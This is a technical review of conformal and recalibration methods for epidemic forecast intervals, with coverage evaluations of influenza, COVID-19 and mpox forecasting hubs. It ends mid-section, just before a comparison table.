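Forecasters can combine model-based and conformal methods. The model sets the centre and shape of the forecast, including how fast uncertainty grows with the horizon, and the conformal step uses the model's past errors to correct the interval's width. If those errors are exchangeable with the next one, the corrected interval has the conformal coverage guarantee even when the model is wrong.

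### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from the lower end l and upper end u of a model's interval. They score each past outcome y by

$$E=\max\{\,l-y,\;y-u\,\}$$

The score E is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, counted as positive if the outcome falls outside the interval and negative if it falls inside. An outcome 30 admissions inside the nearer end therefore scores −30. The correction Q is the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of the n past scores, and the new interval runs from l − Q to u + Q, where l and u are the ends of the original interval. The proof for split conformal intervals applies unchanged because E is a conformity score.

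Suppose a model's 90% interval for next week is 150 to 250 admissions, and 19 past forecasts have known outcomes. The correction, Q, is then the second-largest score. If the two worst misses were 40 and 22 admissions outside their intervals, Q is 22 and the interval widens to 128 to 272. If 18 of the 19 outcomes fell at least 15 admissions inside their intervals, and the one closest to an endpoint among those 18 was exactly 15 inside, Q is −15 and the interval narrows to 165 to 235.

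A correction measured in admissions, like an absolute-error score, suits only one level of counts. A correction of 22 would turn a summer interval of 15 to 25 into 0 to 47, and a correction of −15 would push its lower end above its upper end. Correcting on the log scale largely solves this, since a correction of 0.10 turns 150 to 250 into 136 to 276, and 15 to 25 into 14 to 27.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 standard regression data sets with a 90% target. The correction raised coverage from 88.5% to 90.1% for quantiles from a neural network, and lowered it from 92.6% to 90.3% for quantiles from random forests, which combine many decision trees. The corrected neural network intervals were about a third shorter than split conformal intervals built from a network's point forecasts. The researchers split the data at random, which makes the scores exchangeable, so these coverage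 figures mainly confirm the theorem. Sesia and Candès (2019) found in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* that Romano and colleagues' method typically gives tighter intervals than another method that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression.

If a model misses mostly on one side, as is common with skewed counts, the forecaster can calibrate the two ends separately, as with signed errors. The forecaster adds the ⌈(1−α/2)(n+1)⌉-th smallest value of y − u to the upper end and subtracts the value of l − y with the same rank from the lower end. With 19 scores and a 90% target, both are the largest values. In the example, the largest value of y − u is 40. If the outcome closest to the lower end was 10 admissions above it, the interval becomes 160–290, compared with 128–272 from the joint correction. Separate calibration gives a stronger guarantee, because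 each kind of miss has a probability of at most 5%, but it lengthened the neural network intervals by 13% on average on the 11 data sets.

Conformal PID control can update such corrections every week, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did for an ensemble of COVID-19 forecasts. But correcting the 11 FluSight intervals separately can make them cross, because each level has its own scores. Correcting the whole predictive distribution at once avoids this.

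### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution. Funk and colleagues used it to check their Ebola forecasts. For the negative binomial forecast with mean 200 and size parameter 10, an outcome of 317 has a PIT value of about 0.95. The histogram of PIT values is flat for calibrated forecasts, U-shaped if the intervals are too narrow and humped if they are too wide.

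If outcomes follow a normal distribution and the model's variance is half the true one, its 90% intervals contain 76% of outcomes, and 24% of PIT values fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of 10%. If the model's variance is twice the true one, the intervals contain 98% of outcomes. A PIT histogram that rises to the right means the forecasts are too low.

A forecast can have a flat histogram without being useful. For example, a forecaster who ignores current data and always issues the long-run distribution of counts also gets a flat histogram.

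To recalibrate, the forecaster estimates the cumulative distribution G of past PIT values and applies it to the new forecast:

$$F^*(y)=G(F(y)),\qquad f^*(y)=g(F(y))\,f(y)$$

In this formula, f is the forecast density and g is the density of the PIT values. If 95% of past PIT values were below 0.98, the new 95% quantile is the old 98% quantile. For the forecast of 200, this raises the 95% quantile from 317 to about 354. The recalibrated quantiles cannot cross because G, the cumulative distribution of the PIT values, never decreases.

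### Twenty-seven influenza forecasters

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022) applied this method to 27 models from the FluSight Network, a group of US influenza forecasting teams. The models had forecast the percentage of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, nationally and in ten regions, over nine seasons from 2010–11 to 2018–19.

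The method combines three versions of G. One fits a smooth curve closely to the past PIT values, one fits a beta distribution, which has only two parameters, and one leaves the forecast unchanged. The weights on the three versions maximise the average log score, the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. For each forecast, the method uses PIT values from other seasons within three weeks of the same calendar date, pooled over all 11 locations.

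The expected gain in log score follows in two steps. The recalibrated density is the old one multiplied by g(F(y)), so the log score changes by log g(F(y)). The PIT value p = F(y) itself has density g, so the average change is

$$\mathbb E\big[\log f^*(y)-\log f(y)\big]=\int_0^1 g(p)\log g(p)\,dp=-H(g)$$

H is the entropy of the PIT distribution. It is zero for a flat histogram and negative for any other, so the expected gain, −H, is never negative. In the normal example, the gain is 0.15 when the model's variance is half the true variance and 0.10 when it is twice the true variance. A gain of 0.10 means that the recalibrated forecasts assign, as a geometric average, about 10% more density to the actual outcomes than the original forecasts do.

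For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, recalibration improved the log score of almost all 27 models. The average gain was about as large as that from shortening the horizon by one week. Gains in log score closely matched gains in entropy, as the formula predicts. PIT histograms became nearly flat for all but two very similar models, both of which scored worse than a forecast that gives every value the same probability.

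Recalibration also improved the network's combined forecast, by about as much as two extra days of data would have. Combining the models before recalibrating worked better than the reverse, because an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated.

These gains are somewhat optimistic for real-time use because Rumack and colleagues held out one season at a time, which meant correcting early seasons with errors from later ones.

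### In-sample and conformal guarantees

Rumack and colleagues' guarantee is in-sample. Recalibrating past forecasts with their own PIT distribution makes those forecasts calibrated and improves their average log score. For future forecasts, the gain depends on the PIT distribution staying the same and on having enough PIT values to estimate it.

Split conformal prediction scores each past forecast by the distance of its PIT value from 0.5. Its coverage guarantee applies to the next outcome and accounts for the number of past forecasts. If the 18th smallest of 19 distances is 0.48, the 90% interval runs from the model's 2% quantile to its 98% quantile. For the forecast of 200, this widens the interval from 106–317 to about 90–354.

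Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, prove a general link between in-sample calibration and calibration for the next outcome. The forecaster adds a candidate outcome to the past data, recalibrates on the enlarged data set and repeats this for every possible outcome, which produces a band of predictive distributions. If the data are exchangeable and the procedure is calibrated in-sample, the band contains a distribution that is calibrated for the next outcome. In the simplest case, with n past values, the band is 1/(n+1) thick, or 5 percentage points for n = 19 and 2 points for n = 49. The forecaster does not know which distribution in the band is the calibrated one, so a thick band gives little information about the 97.5% or 99% quantile.

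### Tail probabilities from the last fortnight

COVID-19 had no earlier seasons to learn from, so *Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models* (Picard and Osthus, 2022) uses the errors that became known in the last 14 days, pooled over the 50 US states. With daily forecasts, this gives 700 errors. For each of these forecasts, Picard and Osthus compute the probability that the model gave to a count higher than the one observed.

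In their example, 2.5% of these tail probabilities are below 0.01 and 97.5% are below 0.98. The next 95% interval therefore runs from the count with a 98% forecast probability of being exceeded to the count with a 1% probability. These are the model's 2% and 99% quantiles, which replace the usual 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. For a forecast of 200, the interval widens from about 93–345 to about 90–380, almost entirely at the upper end.

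Picard and Osthus show that the expected share of errors in each tail is correct even if errors are correlated between states or days, provided that each state's error distribution stays the same. But correlation makes the estimate from any one fortnight much less precise than an estimate from 700 independent errors. Like other pooled calibration methods, this one targets only average coverage across the states.

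The researchers tested the method on COFFEE, a COVID-19 model, using its forecasts of cumulative deaths from June 2020 to March 2021. Recalibration greatly reduced the model's overconfidence one week ahead. At two and three weeks, the 90%, 95% and 98% intervals improved but still missed the actual number of deaths too often. The researchers attribute this mainly to delay, because the newest errors available for two-week forecasts come from forecasts made 14 to 27 days earlier, and the model's errors may have changed since then.

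### COVID-19 nowcasts in Germany

A nowcast estimates what an incomplete count will be once late reports arrive. In *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) recalibrated eight models' daily nowcasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations in Germany, issued between 29 November 2021 and 29 April 2022. They used the first 70 days only for training and evaluated the nowcasts on the remaining 81.

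Their correction scales the hospitalisations that a model expects to be added. If x is the count reported so far and q is one of the model's quantiles, the new quantile is

$$q^{\text{post}}=x+\phi\,(q-x)$$

Each quantile level has its own factor φ, which minimises the pinball loss over up to 90 past days. In the best-performing version, the factor also depends on how many days before the nowcast the target date falls. If 500 hospitalisations have been reported and the 97.5% quantile is 800, a factor of 1.2 raises the quantile to 860, because it multiplies only the 300 not yet reported. The adjusted quantile cannot fall below the number already reported.

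Most of the original intervals were too narrow. Recalibration brought coverage closer to the nominal level and lowered the average WIS for almost all models, but the benefit depended on what was wrong with each model:

| Model | Main fault | Effect of recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| LMU | Intervals far too narrow | Wider intervals, with a better WIS across horizons and dates |
| SZ | Estimates too low | Bias largely removed; better WIS for dates further back, slightly worse for the most recent ones |
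| KIT | Errors that depend on the day of the week | Little improvement, since one factor cannot correct different biases on different days |

The gains from recalibration were too small for any single model to match the average WIS of the plain mean or median of all eight original models. Recalibrating that mean or median improved its coverage but worsened its WIS. Amaral and colleagues suggest that it needed too little correction for the benefit to outweigh the error in estimating the factors. They also note that the WIS penalises overconfidence only weakly.

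Because the data were revised over time, the researchers treated a count as final after 40 days, so on the first day of the evaluation only 30 of the 70 training days had final outcomes. They filled in the missing outcomes with the latest median of the combined nowcast, since discarding those 40 days would have removed the most recent evidence. Filling them in improved the WIS of almost all models. A version that also allowed for uncertainty in the filled-in values took much longer to compute and made little difference.

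Some counts kept rising after 40 days. The recalibrated intervals are for the 40-day count, so they may be too low for the eventual total.

### Conformal sets from a Bayesian model

*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) uses a Bayesian model's posterior predictive density to score how well an outcome fits. The prediction set contains every count whose density is high enough compared with the densities of past outcomes. This set has the usual conformal guarantee even if the prior is wrong.

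The paper avoids the repeated refits of full conformal prediction by reweighting the parameter sets θ₁, …, θ_T already drawn from the posterior. For a candidate count y in situation x, the weight of the t-th set is

$$w_t=\frac{f_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} f_{\theta_s}(y\mid x)}$$

Reweighting gives more weight to parameter sets under which y is likely. This approximates a refit, so the exact guarantee no longer applies automatically. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (2026) proposes a correction that gives such approximations a distribution-free guarantee, and demonstrates it on a Bayesian linear model.

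Full conformal prediction cannot be used with models in which transmission follows a random walk, but the forecaster can use split conformal prediction and score each past outcome against the forecast issued at the time. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops this approach for time series, using several scores based on the predictive distribution. The resulting intervals can be asymmetric, and in principle a prediction set can consist of separate ranges, for example if the predictive distribution has one peak for a decline and another for a new wave.

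Raw density is a risky score for epidemic counts because it falls as the forecast spreads over more counts. For a correct negative binomial forecast of 20 admissions with size 10, the 90% set contains every count whose probability is at least about 1.2%. For a forecast of 200 with the same size, even the most likely count has a probability of only 0.6%, so a threshold learned in quiet weeks would exclude every count. Scores based on PIT values avoid this problem.

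### Calibration on simulated epidemics

If the record of past errors is too short, a model can generate a longer one. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (Engsig-Karup, 2026) simulates 999 epidemics with known parameters, adds noise and runs the same estimation procedure on each. The errors in the estimates are the conformity scores. The intervals are for parameters such as the transmission rate, not for future counts.

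The guarantee holds on average over the population of simulated epidemics, and it assumes that the real epidemic could have come from that population. On new simulations from 11 disease models, 90% intervals contained all parameters at once in 87% to 92% of cases. In another test, Engsig-Karup treated three recovery rates as exactly known. Coverage was 90.9% when the rates matched their assumed values but 2.4% when they varied by up to 20% either way. Including that variation in the calibration epidemics restored coverage to 89.9% but widened the interval for the transmission rate from about ±0.7% to ±8%.

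This conformal procedure has a model-based guarantee. The range from which the simulations draw their parameters acts much like a Bayesian prior, and averaging over simulated epidemics resembles averaging over that prior. On data from a 1978 influenza outbreak in a British boarding school, the procedure gave a 95% interval of 2.97 to 4.96 for the initial reproduction number, while an earlier Bayesian analysis gave 2.75 to 3.84. The conformal interval is wider partly because it was designed to hold jointly with the intervals for two other parameters. Nobody knows the true value, so the comparison cannot show which interval is better calibrated.

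### When past errors mislead

A correction estimated from a short record is mostly noise. In Rumack and colleagues' tests, the beta version began to help with two training seasons, or about 150 PIT values, and the more flexible version with four seasons, or about 300. Neighbouring regions share the same flu season, so these values carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones. By a standard approximation, estimating the beta distribution's two parameters from n independent values lowers the expected log score by about 1/n. With ten independent values, this loss would cancel the 0.10 gain from recalibration in the example of a model with twice the true variance.

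If a team changes its model mid-season, the old model's errors become a poor guide to correcting the new one. Suppose the correction based on past errors widens an interval of 150–250 by 22 at each end, and the team then improves its model so that it produces 128–272 without correction. Applying the old correction would give 106–294, which is too wide. Rumack and colleagues recommend running the new model on past seasons and training the recalibration on those forecasts. These runs must use only the data available at the time, and their errors may still be too small if the team had already seen those seasons when it designed the new model.

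Errors that reverse sign during the season are harder to correct. Some models predict too little change from week to week, so their PIT values are too high before the peak and too low after it. Pooled over the season, these values form a U-shaped histogram. Recalibration then widens every interval in both directions, although the forecasts need to move up before the peak and down after it.

Training on the same calendar weeks in other seasons can correct each phase separately, but only if the peaks come at similar times. Suppose that 70% of PIT values are above 0.5 before the peak and 70% are below 0.5 after it, and that the forecaster corrects only how much probability lies on each side of the forecast median. The pre-peak correction raises the average log score by 0.08 if the epidemic is still growing, but lowers it by 0.26 if this season peaked early and the epidemic is already declining.

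Once the peak has passed, models are nearly certain of its height, and their PIT values gather around 0.5. This makes the forecasts look underconfident in the histogram, and using it to recalibrate forecasts from earlier in the season would narrow them before the peak is known. Recalibration improved forecasts of the season's onset, peak week and peak height for only about three-quarters of the 27 models.

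## How often model-based intervals have covered in real time

Forecast hubs keep every interval teams submitted before the outcome was known, so teams cannot adjust their methods afterwards to fit the weeks they missed. In 2024–25, the latest flu season with coverage figures, the 95% intervals of CDC's combined forecast contained 91% of weekly state admission counts. Coverage has been much lower in other periods, and even when average coverage is good, the intervals can miss most states in some weeks.

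The hub records cover a mix of methods, not only purely model-based intervals. The US COVID-19 hub did not restrict methods, as Cramer and colleagues note in their description of its data, and teams submitted compartmental, statistical time-series and machine-learning models, as well as combinations of these. Some forecasts set their interval widths from past errors. The hubs' own baseline, for example, uses the last reported count as its median for every coming week and takes its spread from past week-to-week changes, which makes it close to a split conformal interval around a naive forecast.

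### COVID-19 deaths

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published some of the first widely used forecasts of US deaths. In spring 2020, its 95% intervals contained only 27% to 51% of outcomes. In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) attributed the higher coverage of later versions to much wider intervals. IHME then moved to a compartmental model, IHME-SEIR, which it also submitted to the hub.

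Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models that forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts span 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The table shows results for the 50 states, with all four horizons pooled. A relative WIS below 1 means the model scored better than the baseline.

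| Forecast | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| Hub baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| IHME-SEIR | 25% | 59% | 0.79 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

Only three of the other 27 forecasts had higher 95% coverage than the baseline, which contains no epidemiology. Its intervals, which are based on past changes, were roughly the right width, although most models had a better WIS. Compartmental models had both the highest coverage (UMass-MechBayes) and the lowest (UCLA-SuEIR), so a model's type does little to predict its coverage.

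For most models, coverage of deaths changed little between one and four weeks ahead, because the intervals widened roughly in proportion to the growing errors.

### COVID-19 cases

Case forecasts had worse coverage. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. Of these forecasts, 97% were for counties and only 5,136 were for the whole country.

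Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level. The lowest coverage was 23%. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any of these levels. The forecast with the best coverage, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models with weights its team chose by hand each week. It stopped in June 2021, so its coverage was not tested in the Delta or Omicron waves.

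Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases provide an early signal of deaths, while surveillance provides no comparable signal for cases. European results show the same difference. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers forecasts by 13 teams from October to December 2020, which were generally overconfident. Several models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead for deaths, but only at shorter horizons for cases. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) report in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* that, between March 2021 and March 2022, the European COVID-19 hub's ensemble performed worse at longer horizons for cases, while its performance for deaths stayed stable.

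Lopez and colleagues also assigned each week in each state to an epidemic phase, using estimates of the reproduction number.

| Phase | Coverage of 95% intervals | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Mostly below 95%; under 50% in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves | Too low |
| Peak | Mostly below 95% | Too low for most teams, too high for several |
| Decreasing | Mostly below 95% | Too high |
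| Low point between waves | Highest of the four phases for nearly all teams | Often predicted further decline |

In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the case count in fewer than half of states and territories, even one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, as Omicron spread, most locations' case counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals at every horizon.

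Late reporting does not seem to explain the pattern. When Lopez and colleagues excluded weeks with revised counts, their comparison of forecast scores across phases barely changed.

### Influenza admissions, 2021–23

FluSight switched from forecasting doctor visits to forecasting hospital admissions in 2021–22. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, evaluated 21 team models in the first season and 16 in the second, along with the baseline and the ensemble. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico.

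| Season and forecast | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, ensemble | 89.3% | 86.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| 2021–22, baseline | 82.3% | 84.2% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| 2022–23, ensemble | 85.8% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| 2022–23, baseline | 78.7% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |

Average coverage was lower in the second season because the weeks with poor coverage, though fewer, were much worse. The ensemble's four-week-ahead intervals covered at least 90% of areas in 61% of weeks in 2022–23, compared with 39% in 2021–22. But coverage in the worst week of 2022–23 was 15%, down from 62% in the worst week of the season before. One-week-ahead coverage fell to 29% in late November 2022, shortly before admissions peaked, so the intervals missed in about 37 of 52 areas.

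Almost every model's intervals covered fewer outcomes than they were meant to. The main exception was UMass-trends_ensemble, a combination of simple time-series baselines, whose 95% intervals covered 96% to 98% of outcomes in 2021–22. The next season, the coverage of its four-week-ahead intervals fell to 86%. While admissions were rising and peaking between October 2022 and January 2023, only one submission's 95% intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes. That submission was based on human judgement, and its team submitted too few forecasts for the full evaluation.

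### The latest flu seasons

Coverage has since improved. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* reports state-level coverage for three seasons, pooled over the current week and the next three. CDC's operational ensemble takes the median of the submitted forecasts at each quantile level. The trained ensembles, which the researchers built afterwards, give more weight to models with a good WIS over the previous two, four or six weeks.

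| Season | Operational ensemble, 50% intervals | Operational ensemble, 95% intervals | Six trained ensembles, 95% intervals | Baseline, 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 46.3% | 81.2% | 81.5% to 88.4% | 67.8% |
| 2023–24 | 50.7% | 92.1% | 94.2% to 95.8% | 86.2% |
| 2024–25 | 61.3% | 91.4% | 93.4% to 94.9% | 77.8% |

These figures make the ensembles look somewhat better than they were, because the evaluation leaves out the first weeks of each season, before teams had built up a record for training. In 2022–23, when the season came unusually early, this excluded much of the rise.

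In 2024–25, the operational ensemble's 50% intervals contained the observed value more than 50% of the time, and its 95% intervals less than 95% of the time. The mismatch was larger at national level, where coverage was 70.2% for the 50% intervals and 91.7% for the 95% intervals. As with the Wisconsin admissions forecasts of 2020, this pattern suggests that the forecasts put too little probability in the tails. The national figures come from only 21 weeks of forecasts, whose target weeks overlap.

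The improvement in 2023–24 may be partly due to the season's moderate severity and ordinary timing. Even so, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, only nine of 28 models, the ensemble and eight others, had 95% intervals that covered more than 90% of outcomes. Coverage was lowest in the week ending 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, so its coverage of 91.4% is better evidence of progress.

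Individual models can still produce intervals that are far too narrow. InfluPaint, which adapts an AI technique for filling in missing parts of images, ranked first of 36 models on average WIS in 2024–25, but its 90% intervals covered 52.6% of outcomes and its 50% intervals only 14.8%, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). The season before, it ranked 24th of 27, with wider 90% intervals that covered 71.7% of outcomes.

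England's forecasts for the same winter extended two weeks ahead. Their 90% intervals often had close to 90% coverage, and those for influenza usually had higher coverage. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* describes a drop in coverage in mid-November, when influenza admissions rose earlier than expected.

For 2025–26, the evidence is CDC's warning that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes, rather than a coverage figure. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) repeated that warning in a week when the ensemble drew on 41 forecasts from 32 groups. By mid-November 2026, the ensemble drew on 46 forecasts from 36 groups, and CDC still gave the same warning. The 2026–27 season has started unusually early, according to Becker's Hospital Review, as did the 2022–23 season, when the ensemble's coverage was worst.

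### Why ensembles cover better than most of their members

Averaging several models' forecasts improves coverage partly by making the central forecast more accurate. Suppose outcomes scatter around their true expected value with a standard deviation of 50 admissions, and ten models each issue a 95% interval that extends 98 admissions either side of a central forecast. That width is right for the scatter alone, but each central forecast also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 50 admissions. A single model then covers 83% of outcomes. Averaging the ten models' interval ends cancels most of these errors and raises coverage to 94% without widening the interval.

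An ensemble's coverage also depends on how its forecasts are combined. Suppose three models give 95% intervals of 100–200, 150–250 and 200–300. Taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends gives 150–250, so the models' disagreement does not widen the interval. A linear pool instead averages the models' predictive distributions, here with equal weight. If those distributions are normal, the pooled 95% interval is 113–287.

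*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares these methods on FluSight forecasts from 2021–23:

| Method | 50% intervals | 95% intervals | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 57.4% | 96.0% | 34.4 |
| Median of quantiles | 47.8% | 81.1% | 37.7 |
| Mean of quantiles | 46.1% | 77.9% | 39.5 |

The linear pool corrected the undercoverage at the 95% level and also had the best WIS, so the better coverage outweighed the extra width in these seasons. Its 50% intervals covered too often, however, and pooling would have made the intervals too wide if the members had been well calibrated.

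With an ensemble, users also don't have to pick a model in advance. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that the FluSight ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year, while no type of model was consistently best. In 2022–23, though, four of the 16 team models had higher 95% coverage than the ensemble.

### Why misses gather at turning points

Combining models cannot remove an error they share. If the central forecasts of all ten models in the example are a further 100 admissions too low because a wave has just begun, the ensemble's coverage falls from 94% to 48%. Models share such errors because most project recent trends forward. Lopez and colleagues found that teams predicted increases most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks, which suggests that teams typically recognised growth when it was about to end.

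A median ensemble may also discard the few forecasts that correctly predict a turning point. Mathis and colleagues note that some individual models are more accurate than the ensemble during rapid change, but that identifying them in advance has been difficult.

Forecasters also have few turning points from which to learn how wide the intervals should be. Shemetov and Weber's team excluded the first two seasons of admissions data as anomalous, which left effectively two seasons for training (*Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, 2025). Lopez and colleagues point out that the flat baseline outperformed most teams in growing and shrinking epidemics only because its intervals were wider.

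Wide intervals can cover outcomes even when the forecasts are too low or too high, but they are less informative. In some state-level waves of COVID-19 deaths, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the hub ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered at least 95%, although the forecasts were too low as deaths rose and too high as they fell. Cramer and colleagues describe those intervals as very wide.

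In real-time forecasts of mpox from July to October 2022, four models' 95% prediction intervals covered only 25% to 75% of observations in the early forecasts for Canada, France, England and Germany, and 100% in later ones. *Real-time forecasting the trajectory of monkeypox outbreaks* reports that coverage generally improved as the outbreaks declined.

Some of the difference in coverage between phases arises because analysts choose the weeks after seeing the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's 95% intervals are calibrated, with 2.5% of outcomes above them, and an analyst later labels the steepest tenth of weeks as growth weeks. If all the outcomes above the intervals fall in those weeks, coverage there is 75%. Cramer and colleagues warn that judging forecasts only at turning points would reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic change. But selection cannot explain why most models' intervals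 also covered too few outcomes over the whole record.

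## Tests of conformal intervals on epidemic data

In tests on epidemic data, the clearest benefit of conformal intervals is that they miss fewer weeks in a row. In a test on COVID-19 deaths in three US states, the longest runs of misses fell from between six and eight weeks to two or three, but the intervals became 37% to 52% wider on average. Tests on influenza and dengue mostly compare conformal methods with one another, so they give little evidence on whether a conformal interval beats a model-based one. The tests are also retrospective, so researchers could already see the outcomes when they computed the results.

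### COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied conformal PID control to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, the combined forecast that CDC used in its official communications. They corrected the ensemble's 80% intervals for deaths four weeks ahead, from late 2020 to late 2022, and calibrated the two ends of each interval separately. The method's scorecaster, which predicts the next correction, was a regression on the three latest errors, case counts and death counts from all 50 states.

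| State and forecast | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Mean width (deaths) | Median width (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, ensemble | 82% | 6 | 625 | 512 |
| California, conformal PID | 86% | 2 | 858 | 688 |
| New York, ensemble | 78% | 8 | 310 | 249 |
| New York, conformal PID | 85% | 3 | 472 | 440 |
| Texas, ensemble | 75% | 7 | 556 | 482 |
| Texas, conformal PID | 85% | 2 | 827 | 706 |

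The benefit of the correction is that misses cluster less. During California's winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble kept forecasting too few deaths, and its intervals missed in eight weeks out of ten, while the corrected intervals missed in three. This example probably overstates the typical benefit, because the ensemble did unusually badly then, but the longest run of misses also became much shorter in the other two states.

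The correction did not bring average coverage closer to the 80% target. The ensemble's coverage was 2 percentage points above the target in California, 2 below in New York and 5 below in Texas. After the correction, it was 6 points above in California and 5 above in the other two states. With about two years of weekly forecasts, the 4-point change in California is only about four weeks.

Mean interval width rose by 37% in California, 52% in New York and 49% in Texas. Much of the increase seems to have occurred in ordinary weeks. In New York, the median width rose by 77%, while the 95th percentile rose by 37%. California and Texas show the same pattern, though less strongly.

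A forecaster could also widen the ensemble's intervals by multiplying their widths by a constant. If errors were normally distributed around the forecast, a 37% stretch would raise coverage in California from 82% to about 93%. The same calculation gives 94% for New York and 91% for Texas, compared with the 85% to 86% that conformal PID control achieved at the same average width. The ensemble's actual misses came in runs on the same side of the interval, so a uniform stretch would probably have gained less than this. Without testing a uniform stretch on the actual data, it is hard to tell how much of conformal PID control's improvement came from widening the intervals at the right time.

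The paper does not report the interval score, which would show whether the extra width was worthwhile. For an 80% interval, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. California's intervals grew by 233 deaths on average, so the score improved only if the average distance outside the interval, counting covered weeks as zero, fell by more than 23 deaths. The ensemble missed 18% of the time, so the distance would have had to fall by about 130 deaths per original miss. The corresponding figures are about 74 in New York and 108 in Texas. Reductions of this size are plausible in a large winter wave.

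Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the scorecaster, which could learn from the ensemble's errors in other states. They also note that the winter wave hit most states at similar times, which limits how much early warning the delayed errors from other states could give. The COVID-19 test compares the ensemble only with the complete method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scorecaster and how much from the components that react to past misses.

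The ensemble's forecasts were the ones issued at the time, but the paper does not state whether the death counts used for the correction were first reports or later revisions. If they were revised, the method had better feedback than a forecaster would have had in 2020.

### Nineteen influenza models

Susmann and colleagues tested four adaptive conformal methods on forecasts from 19 FluSight models. The models forecast the national percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness one week ahead. They used the 2010–11 season to start the methods and evaluated them on the six seasons from 2011–12 to 2016–17, with coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

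All four methods kept average coverage within 10 percentage points of the target for every model. Scale-free online gradient descent (SF-OGD) did best, staying close to the target throughout. Interval widths were similar across methods, though those from strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP) were slightly narrower and changed most from week to week. The two methods that combine several copies of ACI, aggregated ACI and fully adaptive conformal inference, had the steadiest widths.

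The tests of the 19 models are not independent, because all the models forecast the same national series. If one model forecast a season poorly, many of the others probably did too.

SF-OGD's good result may also depend on how stable the errors were. In a separate simulation, Susmann and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the outcomes from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through each series. SF-OGD and SAOCP then covered too few outcomes, while the other two methods stayed close to the target. The researchers had chosen each method's settings using data from before the change, as a forecaster facing a new wave would have to do.

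In one of the influenza examples, the conformal intervals extended to unrealistically low values, a problem that average coverage does not measure. In 2011–12, a statistical time-series model forecast too little illness for much of the season, and the conformal methods widened the intervals to reach the observed values. Because the intervals were symmetric on the log scale, widening them also moved their lower ends down. The same happened during the growth phase of 2012–13. Calibrating the two ends separately, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did, would have avoided much of this.

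The published code gives each method one observed value per week, so the test doesn't reproduce the data revisions forecasters faced. The case study also uses only the models' point forecasts. FluSight models also issued probability distributions, and intervals from those would have provided a model-based comparison on the same weeks.

### Neural conformal control against other conformal methods

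Li and Rodríguez compared their neural conformal control with four other conformal methods, all applied to the same point forecasts from a neural network. The influenza data cover doctor visits in the 2021–22 to 2023–24 seasons, and the COVID-19 data cover hospital admissions in 2021–22. They retrained the method as new data arrived, to imitate real-time use, but do not state whether each week's data were first reports or revised values.

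Their calibration score is the absolute gap between empirical and nominal coverage, averaged over 11 nominal levels. A score of 0.10 means coverage was off by 10 percentage points on average. Each cell in the table gives this gap in percentage points, followed by the WIS. Lower is better for both, and WIS values are comparable only within a column. Before scoring, the researchers sorted any intervals that crossed.

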